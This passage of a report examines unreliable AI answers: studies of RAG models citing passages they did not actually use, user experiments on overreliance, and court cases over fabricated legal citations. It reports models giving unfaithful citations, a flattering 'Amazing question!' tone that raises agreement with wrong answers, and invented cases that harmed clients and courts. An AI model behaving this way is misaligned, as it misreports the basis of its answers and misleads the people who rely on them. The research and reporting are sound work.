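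Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which the company Cohere trained for RAG. They took a few words from a statement with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of another document, and ran the model again. The added words supported nothing by themselves, so the model had no good reason to cite that document. It still cited the document in 12 percent of cases when the document was random, 57 percent when it was relevant but the first answer had not cited it, and 55 percent when the first answer had cited it for something else.

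Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. In one run, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

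The planted words moved the citation to a relevant but previously uncited passage in 9 to 15 percent of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3 percent of cases on a set based on other web pages.

The control mattered most for passages that the first answer had already cited for something else. Without the planted words, the model cited these passages 100 percent of the time, because the researchers had selected passages that it already cited. With the planted words, it cited them somewhere in its answer 79 to 90 percent of the time, so this high rate is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations. The 55 percent from the earlier study is hard to interpret without a similar control. The 57 percent does not have this problem, so it probably differs from the newer results because the models and the scoring were different.

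Khan and Bhuyan describe about one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions as unfaithful, but their test measures how often planting four words in a passage changes the citation. A citation may be post-rationalized even if it doesn't change. When a citation does change, the model may be following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage now contains the words of the claim. The researchers acknowledge this last possibility but have not checked by hand how often it occurs.

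They also tested three models that other researchers had made by further training the same Qwen model to search and give correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on the web-based questions, though the study could have missed changes smaller than about 7 percentage points. The training had rewarded right answers and, for one model, good search steps, but never the choice of citation.

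A lawyer who only wants to know whether a statement is true needs a good source that supports it, even if the model never used that source. Faithfulness, meaning whether the model used the source it cites, matters when the firm has to fix an error. When a chatbot repeats an outdated rule and cites the firm's handbook, correcting the handbook won't help if the rule came from the model's training. The firm can check by changing the rule in a copy of the handbook, giving the chatbot that copy, and asking the question several times. If the answer stays the same, the handbook was probably not its source.

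### Why repairs have side effects

Retraining a model to correct one answer can change its other answers, because they depend on the same parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, w₁ and w₂. Its score for the right answer to question A is w₁ + w₂, and its score for an answer to question B is w₁. A training step that raises the score for A by 1 adds 0.5 to each parameter. This also raises the score for B by 0.5, although nobody trained the model on B.

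For a small training step of size η that raises the score f for question A, the general rule is

change in f(B) ≈ η × ∇f(A) · ∇f(B)

Here ∇f lists how strongly a score responds to each parameter. To a first approximation, B is unaffected only when the dot product of the two lists is zero. A developer could check this for any chosen pair of questions, but not for every question users might ask, and real training involves many steps. With the three-report index, the developer didn't need to list possible questions, because the entries showed which documents any query could gain or lose.

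A new prompt doesn't change the parameters, but it becomes part of the input for every question, so even a short instruction can affect many answers. In Moon's experiment, one added line raised abstentions from 20 to 91 percent.

Developers therefore have to test for side effects. If they find no new errors in 1,000 randomly chosen questions, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a service that answers a million questions a day would give up to 3,000 new wrong answers daily.

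Changing the retrieval part of a RAG system can have side effects too. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that retrieving more passages made it more likely that the right evidence was among them. Answer quality rose at first and then fell, possibly because the extra passages made the evidence harder for the model to pick out.

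Leung and colleagues used their diagnoses to improve their system. They split documents at the ends of sentences, retrieved more passages and gave more of them to the model. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. Errors traced to chunking, retrieval and reranking fell from 560 to 246, but errors in the written answer rose from 272 to 288. Among these, fabrications rose from 34 to 53.

The repair may not have caused the increase in fabrications, since some questions that had previously failed at retrieval may now have reached the model and failed there instead. The labels are also unreliable, because the program's labels matched people's on the specific type of error only 40 percent of the time. The totals also don't show how many answers changed. A drop of 298 errors could mean the repair fixed 298 answers and spoiled none, or fixed 400 and spoiled 102. The difference matters to anyone who had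 relied on a spoiled answer, so developers should compare the old and new systems question by question.

### Are rules really easier to repair?

Large rule-based systems have also had serious maintenance problems. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used XCON to work out which components each customer's order needed. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. It still performed well, but its maintainers were finding it increasingly hard to change.

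An engineer could read any one of XCON's rules, but one rule's conclusion could trigger another, so a small edit could have distant effects. The effects of repairing the accident search were easy to predict because saved Boolean queries are explicit and do not trigger each other. XCON's maintainers still had an advantage over someone repairing a language model, because they could replay a failed order and see which rules had fired.

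Finding the cause of an error depends as much on access to the system as on its design. The Post Office's Horizon accounting system ran on conventional code, but the people held responsible for its figures could not inspect that code.

A further objection is that users rarely need to know the cause of an error. A lawyer who looks up an invented case and does not find it can delete the citation without knowing why the system invented it. The objection is right for a single brief, where investigating the cause would waste the lawyer's money.

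Knowing the cause of an error helps the lawyer find other errors. A lawyer who discovers that `drunk!` missed "inebriated" can rerun other searches that used `drunk!` without "inebriated". A lawyer who finds one case invented by the chatbot has no similar way to identify its other bad answers, and has to check each one or accept the risk.

Inspectable answers can also be less accurate. *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on 120 puzzles, each giving a few examples of a hidden rule for changing a grid of colours. The model solved 93 when it only had to produce the final grid. When it had to write a program that anyone could run and read, the best method solved 68. The comparison somewhat favoured the grid-only answers because they were allowed more computing, but adding computing did not close the gap in the researchers'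 tests.

For 106 of the puzzles, the researchers obtained a readable program that reproduced every example, but for at least 38 of those, the program they submitted gave a wrong answer for the new grid. Someone could still read such a program and find the faulty rule, which is impossible when the answer is only a grid.

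## Experiments comparing chatbots with search engines

A wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it. Researchers measure how often people act on wrong answers by randomly assigning them a chatbot or a search engine, giving everyone the same questions and comparing the results. Random assignment matters because people who prefer chatbots may differ from people who prefer search engines, for example in how carefully they check answers.

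### Choosing between two cars

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run in spring 2023 with 90 people in the United States. Participants imagined running a city delivery service that needed vehicles with plenty of room for packages but short enough to park easily. For each of five pairs of SUVs, they had to choose the one with the higher ratio of cargo space to length. One group used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing, which returned a list of links. The other 51 people used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences but had no access to web pages.

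In the first four tasks, the GPT-3.5 tool usually gave correct figures. The fifth task was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made it look like the smaller car when it was actually the roomier one.

| | Search engine | GPT-3.5 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
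| Average queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choices, first four tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Right choices, fifth task | 93% | 47% |
| Overall experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

Chance could easily explain the difference between the groups on the first four tasks, but not on the fifth. Search engine users found the fifth task no harder than the others, so the question itself would not have given chatbot users a reason to be more careful. The two groups also rated their results as equally reliable.

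Whether people using GPT-3.5 chose the right car depended entirely on the answer they received. Of the 51 people, 24 (47 percent) got a right answer and all chose the right car. The other 27 got a wrong answer and chose the wrong car, and none of them asked about either car again.

The way people worded their questions had a large effect on whether they got a right answer. Of the 30 people who asked only one question, 23 got a wrong answer, and most of those had pasted in the question from the instructions. Most of the seven who got a right answer had put the question in their own words. All 11 people who asked four or more questions got right answers, perhaps because they asked about one car and one measurement at a time.

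The GPT-3.5 tool saved 1.8 minutes per task but lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points on the hard one. Suppose one task in ten is of the hard kind and the two tools are equally accurate on the rest. Using GPT-3.5 then adds 0.1 × 0.46 = 0.046 wrong choices per task, so it pays only if

0.046 × cost of a wrong choice < 1.8 minutes

A wrong choice must therefore cost less than about 39 minutes. The threshold depends on how common hard tasks are:

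| Share of hard tasks | GPT-3.5 pays if a wrong choice costs less than |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5, as in the experiment | 20 minutes |
| 1 in 10 | 39 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 6.5 hours |

Someone who bought the wrong delivery vehicle would lose far more than 39 minutes. If the lawyer in the earlier example values time at $60 an hour and a mistake costs $2,000, the faster tool is worth using only if fewer than about one in 511 tasks are hard. These thresholds are rough. If GPT-3.5's 3-point lead on easy tasks were real, the 39 minutes would rise to about 95. The experiment also can't show how common hard tasks are, because the researchers deliberately chose one on which the model failed.

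The experiment does not compare a learned system with a rule-based one either, since Bing uses learned ranking. The search group had the advantage of seeing existing pages, which often compared the two cars side by side. The task also suited a search engine because both cars had names, and Blair expected searches to work well for named things. People needed only a few facts, so the experiment could not measure what searchers miss when they need every relevant document, as the STAIRS lawyers did.

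### Studies in which chatbots did as well

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes several other studies that found chatbots to be as good as search engines on average. Liang and colleagues had people use both Bing Chat and Bing Search across 24 tasks. They performed the same with both, but put in less effort with the chatbot and felt more successful. Kaiser and colleagues asked people to pick the best of several options using either ChatGPT or Google. ChatGPT users visited fewer other websites and did no worse.

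In a study by Si and colleagues, people who checked claims with ChatGPT's help were faster than people who read Wikipedia passages, and about as accurate. But they did worse when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong.

Similar averages can hide this kind of failure. If only one in twenty tasks in the car experiment had been hard, average accuracy would have been about 93 percent with GPT-3.5 and 92 percent with the search engine, even though GPT-3.5 users got more than half of the hard tasks wrong.

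Web searches can also mislead. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues on false or misleading news articles. Searching online to evaluate one of these articles made people 18 to 22 percent more likely to rate it as true.

### Flagging doubtful figures

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether showing the model's uncertainty would help. All 120 participants used a language model, this time GPT-3, to compare three pairs of SUVs. For one group, the program highlighted a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50 percent or less. A second group also saw the other measurements in green, and a third group saw no colours.

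Accuracy was similar on the first two tasks. On the third, where the model's first answer was often wrong, accuracy was 26 percent without colours, 53 percent with red alone and 58 percent with red and green.

The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who first asked for the full comparison, 2 of 19 in the group without colours asked a meaningful follow-up question on either the second or the third task. In the groups with colours, 5 of 24 did so on the second task and 15 of 31 on the third. With colours, people therefore checked more when the answer was likely to be wrong, although about half still accepted it.

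Asking a second question was unusually helpful in this experiment because the researchers had supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the third task. They had also chosen a third task on which the model assigned low probabilities to its errors. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a good warning when a better answer is easily available. In ordinary use, a chatbot may repeat its error, and it may not assign the error a low probability.

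Users gave slightly lower ratings for reliability and overall experience when they saw the colour warnings, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

### Doubt expressed in words

A chatbot can also express doubt in its text. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking 404 people eight yes-or-no questions about medicine, which they could answer using any source they liked. One group saw no AI answers. The other three saw answers with links, which the researchers had obtained from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. Half of these answers were wrong.

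One of the three AI groups saw answers without hedges. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). The researchers added hedges to both right and wrong answers, so a hedge did not mean that an answer was wrong.

People who saw no AI answers got 74 percent of the questions right, compared with 64 percent for those who saw plain AI answers. Adding first-person hedges to the AI answers raised accuracy to 73 percent. With impersonal hedges, accuracy was 68 percent, which was not significantly higher than with plain answers.

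The AI answers largely replaced people's own research. People who saw plain AI answers reported searching the web for 19 percent of the questions, compared with 93 percent for people without AI answers. People with AI answers were less accurate but about as confident in their final choices. They also took longer, at 2.1 minutes per question compared with 1.6, so the time saved in the car experiment does not extend to every task.

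Half of the AI answers were wrong by design, a higher error rate than Google's AI Overviews had on SimpleQA. The published figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen at other rates. Let a be the share of right AI answers that people agreed with, and b the share of wrong ones. Since every question had only two possible answers,

agreement = (a + b)/2

accuracy = (a + 1 − b)/2

People who saw plain AI answers agreed with 80.9 percent of them and got 63.9 percent of the questions right. These figures imply that they agreed with about 95 percent of the AI's correct answers and about 67 percent of its wrong ones. The same calculation can be done for people who saw no AI answers, whose choices happened to match the AI's 58.4 percent of the time.

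| Group | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 83% | 66% |
| Plain AI answers | 95% | 33% |
| AI answers with first-person hedges | 98% | 48% |

Plain AI answers therefore raised accuracy by about 12 points when they were right and lowered it by about 33 when they were wrong. On these figures, they would improve accuracy overall if fewer than about 27 percent of them were wrong. At an error rate of 10 percent, people would get about 89 percent of questions right with plain AI answers and about 81 percent without them. Answers with first-person hedges would improve accuracy overall if fewer than about 46 percent were wrong. These estimates assume that people would treat the answers the same way at any error rate, but they might check even less if errors were rare.

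In the table, first-person hedges also appear to have reduced overreliance without causing underreliance. People agreed with fewer of the wrong answers but no fewer of the right ones. They could not have done this by rejecting every hedged answer, because hedges were equally common on right and wrong answers. A hedge may instead have prompted them to look for evidence. People in the first-person group searched the web for 34 percent of the hedged answers and 23 percent of the others. Their accuracy was about the same on hedged and unhedged answers, so seeing some hedges may have made them more careful even when an answer had none.

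First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system again. A company that wants frequent users therefore has a reason to avoid the wording that helped people most.

Participants said they had relied on reading the linked sources for 64 to 72 percent of answers, but they clicked a link for only 31 to 35 percent. One participant said that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, they assumed the answer was right. Checking only the title would not expose a misgrounded citation, because the title can look suitable even when the source does not support the claim.

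### Judging an answer by how it reads

The exact wording of a chatbot's answer can make a large difference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers that began with various phrases:

| Opening phrase | Share of people who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
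| I am certain it's | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. The range is still much wider than the effect of the hedges in the medical experiment. This may be because the medical answers followed the hedge with an explanation and links, which could have reassured people.

Explanations can make an answer more convincing without helping people judge it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o gave to exam and trivia questions. Participants read each answer and its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

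The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own probabilities, which the participants never saw. The models' probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates reached only about 0.6, little better than chance. On the exam questions, participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident in the answers but no better at judging whether they were correct. AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation. This is a reason to be cautious about tools that write long answers, as Westlaw's did.

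The second experiment also varied the wording, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues examined only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's own probability, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

But people's own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. They chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39 percent of the time. A warning is much more useful to people who can look up the answer, like the car buyers who asked a second question.

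### With a search one click away

Yazan and colleagues tested whether access to a search engine is enough to prevent overreliance on a chatbot. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer and links from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones. A button next to the chatbot opened Google's results for the question, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

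Across the six questions, 82 people visited web pages other than AI tools every time, and 63 never visited any. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong had no detectable effect on whether people checked it.

The researchers randomly assigned only two relevant factors: whether each answer was right and whether the chatbot's tone was neutral or warm. The other findings are correlations.

| Finding | Evidence |
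|---|---|
| People were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong | Random assignment |
| A warm tone raised agreement with wrong answers | Random assignment |
| People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate | Correlation |
| Visiting more web pages did not predict accuracy | Correlation |
| People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to search the web | Correlation |

Searching may still help, even though the study found no relation between web visits and accuracy. The researchers picked questions on which web pages disagree, and when the chatbot was to be wrong, they gave it the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but many pages credit Asian elephants, from a more famous 2006 study. A quick search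 could easily seem to support the chatbot's wrong answer. People may also have opened more pages when they were confused, which would hide any benefit from searching.

The right answer to one question is debatable. The researchers chose 2009, when France recognised internet access as a basic human right, as the correct answer over 2000, when Estonia gave it a legal basis. They acknowledge that sources disagree and that the wording makes the question difficult.

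Yazan and colleagues suggest checking a chatbot's answer with other AI tools, but their evidence is weak. People who generally consulted more AI pages were more accurate, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI pages than usual. If the extra pages exposed errors, accuracy should have risen on those questions. The relation between consulting AI pages and accuracy was also statistically significant only when the chatbot's first answer was right. People who use several AI tools may simply be better at this kind of quiz. A second model can also share the first one's mistake, as happened in Demir's test of legal citations.

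The warm chatbot gave the same facts as the neutral one but began with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. It roughly doubled the odds that someone would agree with a wrong answer, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 67 percent. The effect on right answers was almost as large but narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may increase agreement in general. Participants' accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong did not fall significantly, possibly because people who rejected its answer often picked another wrong option. The result for wrong answers deserves attention but is not conclusive, given how many statistical tests the researchers ran.

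People who trusted the chatbot did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot showed the opposite pattern, because they rejected right answers as well as wrong ones. People gave these opinions after seeing the chatbot's answers, so the experiment itself may have partly shaped them.

Yazan and colleagues also treat searching the web for every question as a sign of underreliance, but checking every answer was sensible because half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Someone who checks a right answer and then accepts it loses only time. A study they cite by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues provides better evidence of underreliance. Some people in that study hesitated to accept a model's predictions even though the model was much more accurate than people.

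Some features of the experiment could make overreliance look less common than it is. The researchers removed anyone who agreed with every answer and finished in under five minutes. Many others left instead of installing the browser extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording the pages they visited.

Low stakes could have the opposite effect. Participants earned an extra 10 pence per question, and people in the car experiments received a flat $4 or $5. Someone spending their own money on a car might check more carefully. But low stakes may not be the whole explanation. Yazan and colleagues describe a study by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people followed AI advice against clear evidence, even when it harmed them and others.

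### What people learn along the way

People can spot a wrong answer more easily when they know the subject, so how much they learn while looking things up matters. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared learning from language models and from web searches in seven experiments with 10,462 people, according to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*.

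*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the main experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden, read about the subject using either Google or ChatGPT, and then wrote their advice. In the second, 1,979 people received the same information as either a set of linked websites or a single summary, so any difference between the two groups must come from the format. A third experiment, on advice for a healthier lifestyle, compared Google's ordinary results with its AI Overviews.

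People who read the AI summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and more like other people's. Digital Scholarship reports that people described their knowledge as shallower even when the summaries included live web links.

These results are stronger evidence about effort than about knowledge. Hedrih describes measures based on participants' own reports and the advice they wrote, and neither directly tests what they knew. Participants' pay also did not depend on the quality of their advice. Someone who only wants to know when to plant tomatoes may be happy to learn less if it saves time.

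A smaller experiment had similar results. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer randomly assigned 91 university students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT or Google. The students with ChatGPT used less mental effort, but their inquiry was shallower.

Other studies have found that AI can help people learn. *The calculator analogy* cites four large reviews from 2025 that link the use of language models to moderate or large gains in achievement, although this does not show that a chatbot teaches better than a web search. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues on learning from videos. People who received an AI-generated text summary or mind map did better on an immediate test than people who received neither.

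People in the video experiment received the AI summary along with the original material, but those in the gardening experiment received it in place of the web pages they would otherwise have read. A lawyer may therefore learn more from reading court opinions with a chatbot's summary than from reading the opinions alone, but may learn less from reading only the summary.

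## Recorded losses from acting on wrong outputs

Participants in experiments lose little by accepting a wrong answer. Losses in ordinary life become visible only when people notice that someone acted on a wrong output and record what happened. Courts keep the best records of such losses because lawyers file their arguments in public, opponents have a reason to check them, and judges explain their decisions in writing.

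### Fourteen cases that did not exist

In December 2024 the toy company Flycatcher sued several companies and individuals in a federal court in New York, mainly for trademark infringement. One defendant, Affable Avenue, asked the court in June 2025 to dismiss the claim. Its lawyer's brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist.

A lawyer for another defendant found the problem within two days. He emailed Affable's lawyer a list of at least 13 nonexistent cases and eight real ones that did not contain the words the brief quoted, and asked him to withdraw the brief. Affable's lawyer instead asked the other lawyer to check a corrected draft. The other lawyer refused and told the court.

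In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla ordered Affable's lawyer to explain himself. His response attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 decision in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, but the quotation came from an article about that decision. While waiting for a hearing, he submitted another brief, which cited two nonexistent rulings in a case called *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, and one of the page references led to a dispute over the legal definition of "retail pet stores".

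The lawyer said he had used AI programs to review the first brief three times, and he suspected that one of them had introduced the false citations. Judge Failla did not believe him. She found that AI had generated the citations and that he had never looked them up. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library, but he said he hadn't had time. In terms of the earlier formula, he ran three checks with very little chance of catching an error.

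In February 2026 Judge Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so Flycatcher won that claim without a trial. She postponed assessing damages until the claims against the other defendants had ended. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyers who had reported him. Eslinger (2026), in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, reports that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly.

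After a lawyer submitted citations he had not read, his co-defendant's lawyers asked for $43,086.59 for the work this caused them. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), the judge cut their fees by 10 percent, largely because the lawyer who submitted the citations practised alone and had limited means. The cut was $4,209, which implies original fees of $42,090. At the approved rate of $575 an hour, that is about 73 hours, or almost two weeks of one person's work.

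Affable probably lost the most, although nothing in the opinion suggests that it knew about the false citations. American courts generally treat clients as bound by what their lawyers do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remaining remedy would be to sue the lawyer for malpractice.

Judge Failla imposed the default judgment because the lawyer kept filing false citations after several warnings and gave evasive answers under oath, so the judgment can't be attributed to the 14 false citations alone. If he had withdrawn the brief when his colleague first wrote to him, the loss might have been a few days' work. The loss from a wrong answer therefore depends partly on what people do once they learn it is wrong.

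### Real cases, false quotations

Paying for a specialist product does not remove the risk. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with a brief that began as a draft from CoCounsel, the AI tool from the owner of Westlaw. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug-trafficking case. He was appealing the finding that he had played a leading role, because that finding lengthened his recommended sentence. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, then spent six hours working on the draft himself.

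The brief attributed three nonexistent quotations to real authorities. It also misstated two decisions. It said the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed a finding like Farris's, when the court had upheld it. It also said the defendant in *United States v. Anthony* had won because there was no evidence that he directed anyone, when he had conceded that point and won on a question about how to count participants.

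A search for the case names would not have exposed any of this. Someone had to read the opinions, as the judges did. Their first clue was that the lawyer had filed the brief under the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results".

Farris's lawyer admitted the errors promptly, unlike Affable's, and he had a clean record over 40 years. The court did not fine him, but it refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs before the court would consider his sentence, and nobody estimated the cost of that delay.

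### When a firm's own review fails

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent New York law firm large enough to afford several layers of checking, filed an emergency motion containing AI-generated errors in the bankruptcy proceedings of Prince Global Holdings. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* puts the number of inaccuracies at about 42. They included invented citations, misquoted authorities and legal sources that did not exist, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*.

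The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. Sullivan & Cromwell apologised in a letter to the judge, saying that its lawyers had not followed its AI policy and that its ordinary citation review had then missed the resulting errors. A reviewer with a 90 percent chance of catching each error would miss about four of 42, so with this many missed, it seems that nobody carried out the review properly.

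Judges have begun to hold law firms responsible when their lawyers rely on wrong AI outputs. In an Alabama case that ended in $47,000 of sanctions, the judge criticised a firm for failing to explain how it enforced any policy on the AI tools it paid for and encouraged its lawyers to use, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026). A court in Chicago found 14 misrepresented legal propositions in a brief for the city's housing authority and ordered one lawyer to pay $10,000 and the law firm $49,500, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026).

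Government lawyers have made the same mistakes. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found that a federal lawyer had knowingly submitted a brief with fabricated quotations. In England, a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. A Guardian report, quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), traces the citation to an AI response that appeared during an internet search, so lawyers can pick up a fabricated case without opening a chatbot.

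### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that it held about 712 cases at the end of 2025. By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company.

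Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. With a few exceptions, he leaves out decisions where this was only alleged. The coding appears fairly reliable. When Stanford CIS (2025), a research centre at Stanford's law school, selected 117 American entries about lawyers, it discarded only three, one of them a duplicate.

The count is useful evidence that these errors happen often, but it can't show how risky it is to use AI. In simplified form,

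recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with an error × share of those errors that a court describes

Only the count is known. If twice as many lawyers used AI and courts detected twice the share of errors, the count would double even if each filing were half as likely to contain an error. Use has certainly grown. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier.

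*Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Charlotin's total kept rising because it is cumulative. The fall is as hard to interpret as the earlier growth. Models may have improved, lawyers may have become more careful, or judges may have stopped writing about a familiar problem. Still, the fall casts doubt on forecasts that assume a steady pace, such as one analysis's projection of 1,200 to 1,300 American cases for 2026.

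Detection also affects which errors appear in the record. The same analysis, by the company LawDistrict, examined 3,609 errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that 53 percent were fabricated citations, 26 percent misrepresented real cases and 20 percent were false quotations. Misrepresented cases are harder to detect than fabricated ones, so their true share is probably higher than 26 percent.

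In one Kansas case, the court gave a warning without determining whether the brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin's checking software then found at least two. Many errors never reach a court. If the lawyer in the running example advised a client to settle because of a false rule, no opponent would read the advice and no judge would describe it.

Most recorded cases end without a fine. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, gives these figures for the United States:

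| Year | Cases | With a monetary sanction | With a disciplinary referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | not given | not given |
| 2024 | 37 | not given | not given |
| 2025 | 524 | 97 (19%) | 59 (11%) |
| 2026, to late July | 668 | 58 (9%) | 21 (3%) |

The lower percentages for 2026 could have causes other than more lenient judges. Some sanctions were still to come, and in the Flycatcher case the court ordered payment eight months after the default judgment. The rate could also fall if more of the errors came from people representing themselves, whom courts often let off with a warning. They accounted for about 60 percent of the American cases in LawDistrict's analysis.

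LawDistrict counts more than $1.15 million in recorded monetary sanctions. If its analysis covers roughly the same 1,150 American cases that Charlotin had listed by the middle of 2026, the average is about $1,000 per case. The figure leaves out lost claims, delays and the time judges and opponents spend checking. For someone without a lawyer, these can matter more than a fine. In January 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Texas recommended permanently dismissing a self-represented woman's case after she cited a fabricated decision.

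British counts depend on what qualifies as a case. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts 100 suspected and confirmed cases. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. The Bureau's count includes any problem with AI tools. In one case, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot for "the most tear-jerking" victim statement it could write. This was serious misconduct but not a confident error, because Copilot produced what the officer had asked for.

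### A refunded report and a cheaper flight

Few organisations outside the courts have to publish their mistakes, but errors in a report by the consultancy Deloitte became public in 2025. Australia's employment department published the report that year, which reviewed the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist, including a book credited to a law professor he knew had not written it. The Australian Financial Review reported his findings in August.

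Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, which disclosed that its staff had used a GPT-4o model. The correction cut the reference list from 141 entries to 127 and removed an invented quotation attributed to a court ruling. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee but maintained that the errors did not affect the review's findings or recommendations. Even if so, readers of the original could not verify the advice simply by checking its sources, because some of them did not exist.

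The best-known dispute over a chatbot's advice to a customer involved much less money. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after his grandmother died. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline refused his claim because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page that explained this.

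In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Jake Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada argued that he should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not, so it held the airline responsible for checking the chatbot's answer.

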